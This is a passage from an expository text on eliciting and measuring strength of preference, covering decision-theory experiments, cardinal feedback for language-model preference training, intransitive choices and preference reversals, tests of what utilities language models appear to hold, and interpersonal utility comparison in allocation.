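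In the other experiment, participants chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. After building a ruler, they answered standard gambles about its three inner marks, and their answers should be 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Utility from the trade-off method | Standard gamble, years of life | Standard gamble, money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
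| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

All six averages are higher than predicted, and the first is more than double its prediction. A third method, which fixes the probability at one half and varies the sure outcome, also made people look more risk-averse than the trade-off method did, though for money the difference could be chance. Probability weighting can't explain the whole table unless the weights depend on what is at stake, because a utility of 0.25 matched a 54% chance for years of life but only a 36% chance for money. The samples were small, with 20 people answering the standard gambles about life and 35 answering those about money. The trade-off questions always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the gap.

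Wakker and Deneffe did not ask for difference comparisons, so none of this tests whether one scale serves for both risk and strength of preference. They point out that someone could follow expected utility theory perfectly and still rate outcomes from 0 to 100 in a way that stretches their utilities for gambles. With the trade-off method, however, distorted probabilities would no longer be the obvious explanation if its equal steps differed from the steps that people call equal.

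### The medical error and the spelling error

Developers of language models face a version of the flat-hunter's problem, because improving a model on one prompt may make it worse on another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a model A that corrects a dangerous medical error with a model B that improves the spelling and style of two other answers. B wins on two prompts out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, A is better by 100 to 0.4.

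In one experiment with ordinary DPO training, the loss on 27 of 100 held-out comparisons ended up worse than at the start, while the average loss improved. Training therefore trades some comparisons off against others without any data on how to make those trade-offs.

Their theorem concerns an algorithm that receives any number of comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and then chooses from a set of feasible models. No such algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

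The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the medical prompt and model 2 is better on the spelling prompt. Two developers agree about every pair of answers to the same prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the spelling prompt and prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

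We need a common unit of utility across prompts to choose between models, as we did to compare strengths of preference across contexts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences between models determine the utilities, except for one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt.

The proof establishes more than the theorem states, because the two developers also agree about every gamble between answers to the same prompt. A standard gamble among answers to a medical prompt would therefore give a cardinal scale for that prompt, but would not show how its unit compares with the unit for a spelling prompt.

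### What the theorem leaves open

Comparing answers to a single prompt doesn't show how improvements on different prompts compare, but yes-or-no questions that involve more than one prompt can. Whitfill and Slocum therefore go too far in concluding that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers for how much better one answer is than another.

One such question is which of two whole models someone prefers. It is purely ordinal, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Whitfill and Slocum object that a labeller might need weeks to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3. That is fair for complete models like these, but the question can also compare two models whose responses differ on only a handful of prompts.

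Gambles can also compare strengths of preference across prompts. A developer could choose between correcting the spelling for certain and correcting the medical error with probability p. If the corrections have values of 0.2 and 100 respectively, the two options are equally good when p is 1 in 500.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that ordinary decisions can contain this information. In its example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, the doctor treats everyone who is having a heart attack and nobody else, however bad each kind of mistake would be. If the diagnosis is uncertain, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. A threshold of 10% means that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.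 An observer who knows the probabilities can find the threshold from the doctor's yes-or-no decisions, given enough patients near it.

Comparing two preferences across prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues do, gives only partial information about their strength. If the medical preference is stronger than the spelling preference, we know which of two models to choose when they differ only on those two prompts. But even if the medical preference is stronger than each of two spelling preferences, it may not be stronger than both combined.

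The theorem also doesn't apply to repeated choices between responses to the same prompt if the Bradley–Terry model holds with the same noise for every prompt. The theorem assumes that a person's preference fixes each choice, so repeating a comparison adds no information. If the choices vary, their frequencies measure every difference in utility in units of the noise, which are the same for all prompts.

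Whitfill and Slocum doubt that route, partly for reasons already discussed. People would choose the correct spelling and the correct medical advice almost every time, however much the two differ in importance, and most datasets contain each pair only once. Their remaining reason is unsound. They collected payments for improvements to many different pairs of answers, and found that the payments don't follow the logistic distribution that they think Bradley–Terry implies. But the model's logistic curve describes the variation in repeated choices between the same two answers, and places no restriction on how improvements vary from one pair to another.

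### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to ask for willingness to pay, the most that a person would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If s is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and m is the payment, the training loss is

(s − m)²

The margin in Llama 2's training only keeps pushing the scores apart for longer. Here the payment is a target for the difference between the scores, and the loss rises again if the difference overshoots it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on this loss leads to the most preferred feasible model if there are payments for every pair of answers to every prompt.

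The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. For small sums this is nearly true. Take someone with $1,000 whose utility is the logarithm of what they have left. If they would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first is worth 5.01 times as much to them. If they would pay $500 and $100, it is worth 6.6 times as much. Linearity therefore fails where it matters most, for improvements like the medical correction that someone might pay a great deal for. (People also differ in how much they have to spend, and dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, is only a partial answer.)

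The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of experiments in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ much. Overstating every payment by the same proportion, such as half, only changes the unit, but the comparisons are distorted if people exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for instance because paying to prevent medical errors sounds responsible.

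Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, supplied more than 25,000 judgments. They reported that naming a payment added about 6–10% to the time per comparison. Some judgments were ratio statements instead of payments, in which the labeller valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Each judgment used in training came from a single person, and on a small shared set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. They earned bonuses for agreeing, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would answer.

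Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO on the choices and another on the payments, then compared each model's score differences with payments that neither had seen. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower average squared error. They take this as evidence that the payments contain information about strength of preference that the choices lack.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only one of the models was trained to match the size of the payments. Suppose the payments for three improvements are 1, 2 and 3. A model with score differences of 2, 4 and 6 gets every ratio right, but its average squared error is 4.67. A model that gives all three a difference of 2 has learned nothing about which improvement is larger, yet its error is only 0.67, which is 86% lower. A correlation between score differences and payments would have been a better test.

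### Whether the payments led to better models

In the most convincing experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers which of two models they preferred, where the models differed on only three prompts. The labellers also compared the answers to each prompt, giving both a choice and a payment. Across 401 cases, training on the payments favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO on the choices.

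The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The payments were right in 91.7% of these and DPO in 33.3%, which add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent. Without those ties, 36 cases remain, and the payments were right in 32 of them. This is a large difference, but the true advantage may be smaller, because the experiment began as one of several pilot designs and Whitfill and Slocum expanded it after it gave promising results. DPO was still right five times out of six overall, even though here it does little more than count which model wins on more prompts.

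A second experiment used a reward model in place of people. One language model trained on the exact differences between the reward model's scores, and another only on which answer scored higher. The first improved on the starting model by about 50% more, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strengths would be worth collecting even if that meant collecting only a tenth as many comparisons. The step counts support a seventh rather than a tenth, and only if people could report strengths without error.

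The last experiment used the real judgments and the same training procedure.

| Measure | DPO on choices | Training on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive improvements only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

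Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged importance and separated substance from style. The gains come on important and substantive cases and the losses on style, as we would expect if payments make training concentrate on large improvements. But a coin toss would score 50% on the first measure, so neither model had learned much about which answer people prefer. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points and they report no margin of error.

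The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. At the lowest value Whitfill and Slocum tried, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, against 50% for DPO. At the highest, both scored 34%, which is worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum call the results robust because training on payments never did worse than DPO on the three measures they checked. But it is hard to say how much training on payments helps when changing one setting moves its score from 65% to 34%.

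A developer could also measure how much the medical error matters without using money or probabilities, by asking how many spelling corrections a model has to make to be as good as one that corrects the medical error. If each spelling correction is worth 0.2 and the medical correction is worth 100, the answer is 500. This assumes that improvements on different prompts add up, which Whitfill and Slocum's conditions on preferences between models already imply. The harder problem is that few people have a clear sense of how 500 spelling corrections differ from 300.

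## When one person's answers do not fit one utility function

All the methods so far assume that a person's answers come from one utility function, perhaps with some random error. Psychologists have tested this assumption by looking for patterns that random error can't explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, or reversing a preference when the same question is asked in a different form.

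### Choices that go in circles

If someone's preferences form a cycle, no utility function fits even their ranking. Several experiments in the 1950s and 1960s looked for such cycles and found no more than chance would produce. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore designed options that he thought would produce cycles. They included five gambles, each offering a chance of winning one prize and otherwise nothing.

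| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to judge. Tversky expected that some people choosing between neighbouring gambles would ignore that difference and choose the one with the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose the one with the better chance of winning between gambles 1 and 5, where the difference is easy to see.

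Eight of 18 Harvard students leaned this way in a preliminary session. He then tested those eight once a week for five weeks, giving them each pair 20 times in all. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose gamble 1 over gamble 5 only 15% of the time. Six students' majority choices contained cycles, and a statistical test rejected transitive preferences for five of them. Yet the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

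In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again kept only those who leaned towards the pattern, 15 out of 36, and adjusted the profiles to the size of the ability difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples were circular, compared with the 20% he would expect from people with transitive preferences who make errors. One student, when shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake, but when he heard the rule that produced them, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

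Because Tversky selected both the people and the options, his experiments show that cycles are possible but not that they are common. He also gave a short test to a new group of 36 students. With the gambles in the table, 13 leaned towards the pattern, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps between the chances.

People can also choose in circles without ignoring anything. Suppose someone scores three flats from 1 to 3 on each of three attributes.

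| | Size | Quiet | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flat | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second flat | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third flat | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Someone choosing among three flats might compare each pair one attribute at a time and add up the advantages, with a 2-point advantage counting four times as much as a 1-point advantage. The first flat beats the second because its 2-point lead in size counts 4, while its two 1-point disadvantages count 1 each. For the same reason, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, someone who adds up advantages like this has transitive preferences only if every advantage counts in proportion to the number of points.

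Most theorists consider circular preferences irrational. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) give the usual argument that a person with such preferences could keep paying a little for each swap around the circle and never end up with anything better.

### Cycles or changing tastes

The evidence for cycles is weaker than it first looks. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. One person's order may also change over five weeks. Suppose someone ranks three options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third, and C-A-B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but they will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

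We can check whether changing rankings could explain the choices of the student described earlier. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a circle, so if every answer comes from some ranking, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. This student chose gamble 1 over 3 in 70% of cases, 3 over 5 in 60%, and 5 over 1 in 85%, a total of 215%. No other triple exceeds the limit by more. With 20 choices per pair, the excess is less than one standard error, so we can't use this triple to rule out changing rankings.

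In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of the kind Tversky had in mind, where a person decides by one attribute unless the difference is too small to count.

Other designs may be better at revealing intransitive preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries from a paradox about which of two lotteries is likelier to pay more. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 1, 4 and 4; 3, 3 and 3; and 2, 2 and 5. The first probably pays more than the second, the second probably pays more than the third, and the third probably pays more than the first. They found that cyclic choices can be the most common pattern in such lotteries,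 even after considering whether people with transitive preferences could have produced it by error. So transitivity seems a fair approximation for many choices, but it can fail badly when people are likely to compare the options piece by piece.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The evidence that preferences depend on how we ask is much stronger. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets of about equal expected value. In one pair, a safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. If one utility function determines both answers, the bet they choose should also get the higher price.

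| Participants | Price requested | Bets played for money | Of safe bets chosen, share priced below the long shot | Of long shots chosen, share priced below the safe bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness could produce some reversals in both directions, but it doesn't explain why one direction was so much more common. The 14 people who played for money also had long individual instructions and two chances to reconsider each answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot every time. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points three times, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices.

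They attribute the reversals to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. Results from the 49 pairs in the second experiment support this explanation. The larger the loss on the long shot compared with the loss on the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected prices (0.55) but not choices (−0.03).

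In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but they reproduced it both with and without real payments.

Weak preferences don't explain the reversals either. In the first experiment, participants rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The ratings averaged 3.06 when participants chose the safe bet and later priced it higher, and 3.10 when they chose it but later priced the long shot higher. In the second case, a developer who turned the ratings into margins would record a fairly strong preference for the safe bet, while one who subtracted the prices would record a preference for the long shot.

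Whitfill and Slocum's labellers never priced the two answers separately, so they could not contradict themselves in quite this way. But their payments may still depend too much on whichever feature of an answer is easiest to express in money.

### Do people judge differences at all?

When someone says that one preference is stronger than another, we have treated the answer as a comparison of two differences, but they might be comparing ratios or something else. In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson conjectured that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two things, whether they are asked about a difference or a ratio.

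Torgerson's conjecture can be tested because real differences and real ratios put some pairs in opposite orders. Suppose two weights feel like 2 and 1, and two others feel like 7 and 5. The second pair has the larger difference (2 against 1) but the smaller ratio (1.4 against 2). Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues asked people to judge both differences and ratios, for lifted weights in 1974 and for loudness in 1977. The two sets of judgments put the pairs in essentially the same order, as he had predicted. People gave different numbers for differences and ratios but seemed to compare the stimuli in the same way.

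Ratio statements can mislead when a person perceives only differences. Suppose the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 is asked for ratios and reports 2 for a gap of 1 point, 4 for a gap of 2, 8 for a gap of 3, and so on. They will say that a is 8 times as good as b, b twice as good as c, and c 64 times as good as d. An analyst who takes these ratios literally will infer utilities of 1,024, 128, 64 and 1. Rescaled so that a is 10 and d is 0, these put flat c at about 0.6 instead of 6, so the analyst will recommend the coin toss between a and d when the person would rather have c.

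Asking people to compare differences in preference avoids asking them for numbers, but they may still compare ratios instead. Ratios among 1,024, 128, 64 and 1 have the same order as differences among 10, 7, 6 and 0, because the second set contains the base-2 logarithms of the first. If people really compare ratios, their answers can meet every condition of the uniqueness theorem, but the scale we build will be the logarithm of the one we want, and no further difference comparisons could reveal the mistake.

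To find out which operation people use, Birnbaum and others asked them to compare two differences. The "ratio" and "difference" instructions did give different orders for these comparisons. Birnbaum concluded that people place stimuli on a scale without a true zero, much like cities on a map. One journey between cities can be twice as long as another, even though it makes little sense to call one city twice as far east as another. If preferences work the same way, people may be able to judge that they hold one preference twice as strongly as another, even though calling one option "twice as good" would mean nothing to them. That would support asking people to compare differences, but these experiments mostly used sensations and ratings of words, and people may judge flats or essays differently.

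Psychophysicists have also directly tested the concatenation condition, which lets gaps add up. Bruce Schneider and colleagues asked listeners which of two pairs of tones differed more in loudness, and reported that the answers satisfied both that condition and transitivity. Tones that vary only in loudness are an easier case than flats, which vary in several ways at once. The gap between flats a and b may be mostly about noise, while the gap between b and c is mostly about rent.

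Amster, Akirav and colleagues, in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested a different kind of adding up, across years, with members of the Israeli public. Participants stated their ideal division of a public budget and then compared two-year budgets that departed from it. About 60% answered as if they added the utilities of the two years. Most of this group preferred two years that were each somewhat off their ideal to one ideal year followed by a year with both departures combined. If they do add utilities, this preference implies that a departure from the ideal lowers their utility more on top of another departure than it does alone, so an ordinary choice can show which of two utility differences is larger.

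For the other 40%, we can't read differences from choices that way. Frisch's thought experiment, in which someone chooses the occasion for receiving a good, and Suppes and Winet's trade of appliances depend on the same assumption. A person whose answers violate it may still have a utility function for a single year's budget. Standard formulas for such a function also predicted most participants' choices poorly, but almost 90% answered consistently with the looser assumption that a budget gets worse as it moves away from the ideal.

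### Priorities that no single case can show

People may also care about several things that conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who is helping to design a decision rule, such as one for deciding who gets a donated kidney. The person has several priorities, each with a weight and its own utility function. Those utility functions apply to complete rules, which settle every possible case, but the person is usually asked about one case at a time.

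Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions across cases. Suppose a rule must give each of two equally useful goods to Ann or Ben, and the person wants them to get one each. Asked who should get the first good, the person would choose Ann if Ben gets the second, and Ben if Ann does. Flanigan and Si assume that the person considers every way the rest of the rule might turn out and gives each equal weight. The reasons for choosing Ann and Ben then cancel exactly, so the wish for equality has no effect on the answer.

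Suppose equality has a weight of 90%, and the other 10% goes to favouring Ben, who is family. The person will tend to say "Ben" for both goods, and a learner using the Bradley–Terry model will conclude that Ben should get both. By the person's own weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while a rule that gives each of them one good is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-case comparisons can fix this problem, because every weight on equality below 100% is consistent with the same answers, except for how noisy they are. A stronger wish for equality leaves less weight on the priority that affects the answers, which makes them noisier, as if the person were paying less attention.

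Other priorities lead to answers that mislead the learner. Suppose the person wants Ann to have 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and scores a rule by the negative sum of squared deviations from those shares. One good each scores −0.02, both to Ann −0.32, and both to Ben −0.72. If Ben is going to get the second good, giving Ann the first improves the score by 0.70. If Ann is going to get the second, giving Ben the first improves it by 0.30. Giving a good to Ann is therefore better on average, so the person answers "Ann" to both questions. The learner gives her both goods, although the person would much rather Ann and Ben got one each.

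These results depend on the person not knowing what happens in the other cases. If the interviewer says that Ben is getting the second good, the person's answers immediately reveal the wish for equality. These results also matter for Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to collect payments for improvements on separate prompts. The proposal's guarantee assumes that the value of improvements adds up across prompts, which is false for anyone who wants, for example, a model that is equally helpful to two groups of users.

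### Conflict, indifference and forced answers

A person's priorities may conflict even when they can judge each case separately. Flanigan and Si contrast two choices about a runaway trolley. In one, it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and in the other, either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. People may find both choices hard, but they don't care about the first and care a great deal about both sides of the second.

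In the model, each priority adds evidence for one answer or the other. The weighted evidence is s⁺ for the first answer and s⁻ for the second. The person is indifferent if the total, s⁺ + s⁻, is below some threshold. They are in conflict if the total is above that threshold but the net evidence, s⁺ − s⁻, is too small a share of the total. Evidence of 0.45 for the first answer and 0.40 for the second would be a conflict, while 0.05 and 0 would be indifference. The net is 0.05 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the net, predicts the same answers for both.

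There is some evidence that people feel such conflicts. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study in which each person talked through three choices between kidney patients. They looked for signs of conflict such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying the choice was hard. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices.

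Forcing undecided people to choose can distort what a learner infers, depending on how they make the choice. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates who differed on five features, and a learner estimating the weight of each feature. When undecided, the simulated people followed one of three habits. The losses are percentages of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates.

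| What undecided people do | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that clearly favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are small on average because a learner can get the weights quite wrong and still usually pick a good candidate. The estimated weights are better for choosing a candidate than for describing the person. For example, when the person's answers followed the most important feature, the learner overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs.

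The alternative is to let people say that they can't decide. With moderately high thresholds for indecision, a learner that used these reports had an average loss of 0.03% after 25 questions. The loss was 1.2% for a learner that received only forced choices, even though those choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 1.8% for one that discarded the undecided answers. Asking people to separate conflict from indifference improved the results very little.

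Reports of indecision help because they indicate how large the net evidence is. "I can't decide" puts it within a narrow band, much as a report of equal preference leaves a strip of possible utilities, whereas "the first one" only rules out one side of a line. But the simulation's assumptions favor these reports. The simulated people make errors when they choose between candidates, yet never misjudge whether they care enough to have a view, so every answer gives the learner some error-free information. Flanigan and Si add that real people might say they can't decide just to avoid the effort. The size of the gain remains uncertain until this is tested with real people.

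### Which failures difference comparisons would repair

If a person's choices are really cyclic, so that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, difference comparisons between whole options can't help because there are no utilities to narrow down. Comparisons on a single attribute may still be useful. We could ask whether going from a small flat to a medium one matters more than going from medium to large, and then find out how the person combines attributes. That would describe how they choose without assigning each flat a utility.

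Preference reversals are a different problem, because choosing and pricing each give a usable ranking, but the rankings disagree. Comparing differences doesn't require people to name a price, so it avoids starting from the prize. The ratings of strength that people gave in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment suggest that difference comparisons would agree with the choices, but this agreement would not show that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

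Difference comparisons also would not reveal the wish for Ann and Ben to get one good each if both preferences being compared concern single cases, because equality doesn't affect either preference. The questions have to be about whole rules, or at least about both goods together. An ordinary comparison would then show that the person prefers giving Ann and Ben one good each to giving Ben both, and a difference comparison could show whether that preference is stronger than their preference for Ben over Ann.

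Comparisons of preference strength are most useful for telling conflict from indifference, provided that we compare each option with a baseline. Someone who can't choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers can easily say that they prefer saving their mother to saving nobody more strongly than they prefer sparing a sandwich to sparing nothing, and they can say the same about saving the strangers. These answers show that both options matter to them, which their indecision alone does not. They don't make the dilemma any easier, because asking which rescue matters more repeats the original question.

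### Utilities that do not predict what a language model does

Researchers now also use pairwise comparisons to measure what language models seem to value. The models' choices often fit a utility function well, and they reflect some preferences that nobody intended, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether those utilities predict anything beyond further choices of the same kind.

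They asked seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved, either of people of a given nationality or religion or of animals of a given species, and others were political policies. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model to some of these choices and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 94% of them correctly on average, and at least 89% for every language model and type of outcome.

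Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each task, Zhou and Ackerman compared a piece written when the promised outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking with one written when it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promise.

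| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the models' preferences on their writing was small. The other two rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could recognize the improvement. The models did respond to some promises, and when winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work written without a promise only 40.5% of the time. That may reflect training against helping with harm more than any ranking of outcomes.

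A good fit does not show that a model's preferences are strong. A model that reliably ranks one country above another may have only a slight preference, like someone who always picks the flat that costs a dollar less. Low-ranked outcomes were often good too, such as saving lives, so the difference between the two promises may have been slight. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences affect its behaviour in other contexts. Their experiment supports this for writing quality, but they also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and which requests they refused.

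## Comparing and pooling strengths across people

So far, each utility scale has belonged to one person or one language model. Adding utilities across people requires a common unit, as we saw when Ann and Ben had to share a flat. Difference comparisons can't provide that unit. Suppose Ann and Ben value flats b and c as follows.

| Flat | Ann | Ben | Total | Ben × 10 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
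| b | 7 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 44 | 51 |
| c | 6 | 5 | 11 | 50 | 56 |

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten gives c the higher total instead of b, but it changes none of his answers about differences, ratios or gambles.

Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities would not change which option has the higher total, because it raises both totals equally. A sum therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. A product of people's utilities needs a common zero but not a common unit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this product, called Nash welfare, as a way to favour options with broad approval over divisive ones. For Ann and Ben, the product is 30.8 for b and 30 for c, and b stays ahead if Ben's utilities are multiplied by ten. But adding 10 to Ann's utilities changes the products to 74.8 and 80, which puts c ahead. Difference comparisons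 don't fix anyone's zero either.

### Four ways to set the unit

Suppose Ann's utilities for flats a, b, c and d are 10, 7, 6 and 0, and Ben's are 2, 44, 50 and 0, each in their own unit. Ann would pay $30 a month more for b than for c, and Ben would pay $60 more for c than for b. The middle columns show the size of each preference under four ways of setting a common unit.

| Source of the unit | Ann, b over c | Ben, c over b | Better flat | Assumption |
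|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 0.10 | 0.12 | c | The gap between best and worst matters equally to both |
| Equal variance | 0.28 | 0.26 | b | Their utilities for these flats are equally spread out |
| Money | $30 | $60 | c | An extra dollar matters equally to both |
| Explicit judgment | 1 | At most 0.86 | b | Someone can compare Ann's gains with Ben's |

Equal ranges and equal variance need only each person's own scale, but they make the unit depend on which flats are on the list. If we add a fifth flat that Ben puts at −20 and Ann puts level with d, Ben's range grows from 50 to 70. Under equal ranges, his preference for c over b then shrinks to 0.086 and b becomes the better choice, even though neither of them would take the new flat. With only two flats, both methods give everyone's preference the same size, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote.

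Measuring strength in money avoids this dependence on the list but gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more. If a dollar matters more than twice as much to Ann as to Ben, $30 from her represents a stronger preference than $60 from him. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeller's payments by the standard deviation of that labeller's payments. This replaces the assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone with the assumption that the strengths of everyone's preferences have equal variance.

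The explicit judgment in the table is that Ann would gain at least as much by moving from d to c as Ben would by moving from a to b. Ann's gain is 6 of her points and Ben's is 42 of his, so one of his points is worth at most a seventh of one of hers. His 6-point preference for c over b is therefore worth at most 0.86 of her points, which is less than her preference for b over c. The judgment thus settles the choice between b and c without comparing them directly.

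Pivato allows for such judgments, which compare changes in different people's circumstances. He thinks some are obvious, such as that a bowl of rice does more for a starving man than for one who has just eaten a feast. Others may be impossible to make, so he doesn't require a complete set. We can then keep every unit that fits the judgments we have and recommend an option only if it is better under all those units. But somebody has to make the judgments, and Ann's and Ben's answers about flats can't show that person to be wrong.

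### Allocating goods without adding utilities

In *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, Gerasimou (2026) tries to use strength of preference without adding up utilities. He considers problems in which each person receives one item. In his example, three football fans each receive a ticket to a different match, and they value the tickets as follows.

| Match | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
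|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| 2 | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| 3 | $800 | $20 | $50 |

Fan 3 should get match 3, but fans 1 and 2 both prefer match 1 to match 2. Giving match 1 to fan 1 produces the higher total, because fan 1 values it at $500 more than match 2, and fan 2 values it at $60 more. Gerasimou instead looks at where the gap between matches 1 and 2 ranks among each fan's own gaps. It is the smallest of fan 1's three gaps and the second largest of fan 2's, so his criterion gives match 1 to fan 2.

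The criterion starts with Pareto-efficient allocations, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. It then compares allocations that differ by swaps of items between pairs of people. One allocation is better than another if, in every such pair, the item both prefer goes to someone whose improvement ranks at least as high in their own order of gaps as the other person's does in theirs, and ranks higher in at least one pair. Each person only has to rank the gaps between items, and the gaps don't have to be additive.

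Gerasimou acknowledges that his method still makes an interpersonal comparison. If an improvement ranks fourth among one person's gaps and fifth among another's, he treats the first person's preference as stronger. To give everyone the same number of positions, he assumes that nobody has two equal gaps. He defends treating these positions equally by arguing that the planner has no other information about welfare.

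This criterion can be a poor guide if we also know the sizes of the gaps. Suppose one person's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 5.5, 0.5 and 0, and another's are 10, 6.5, 3.2 and 0. The gap between a and b ranks fifth for the first person and fourth for the second, so the criterion favours giving a to the second. But if we treat the two people's ranges as equal, the first person would gain more, 4.5 points compared with 3.5. Gerasimou takes no position on which approach is better when cardinal utilities are available.

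The criterion also leaves some allocations unranked, for instance when one swap favours the first allocation and another favours the second. With three people and three items, there is always an efficient allocation that no other beats. With four or more, the comparisons can form a cycle, though Gerasimou reports that his simulations rarely produced a case where every allocation was beaten by another.

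### One utility function fitted to many people

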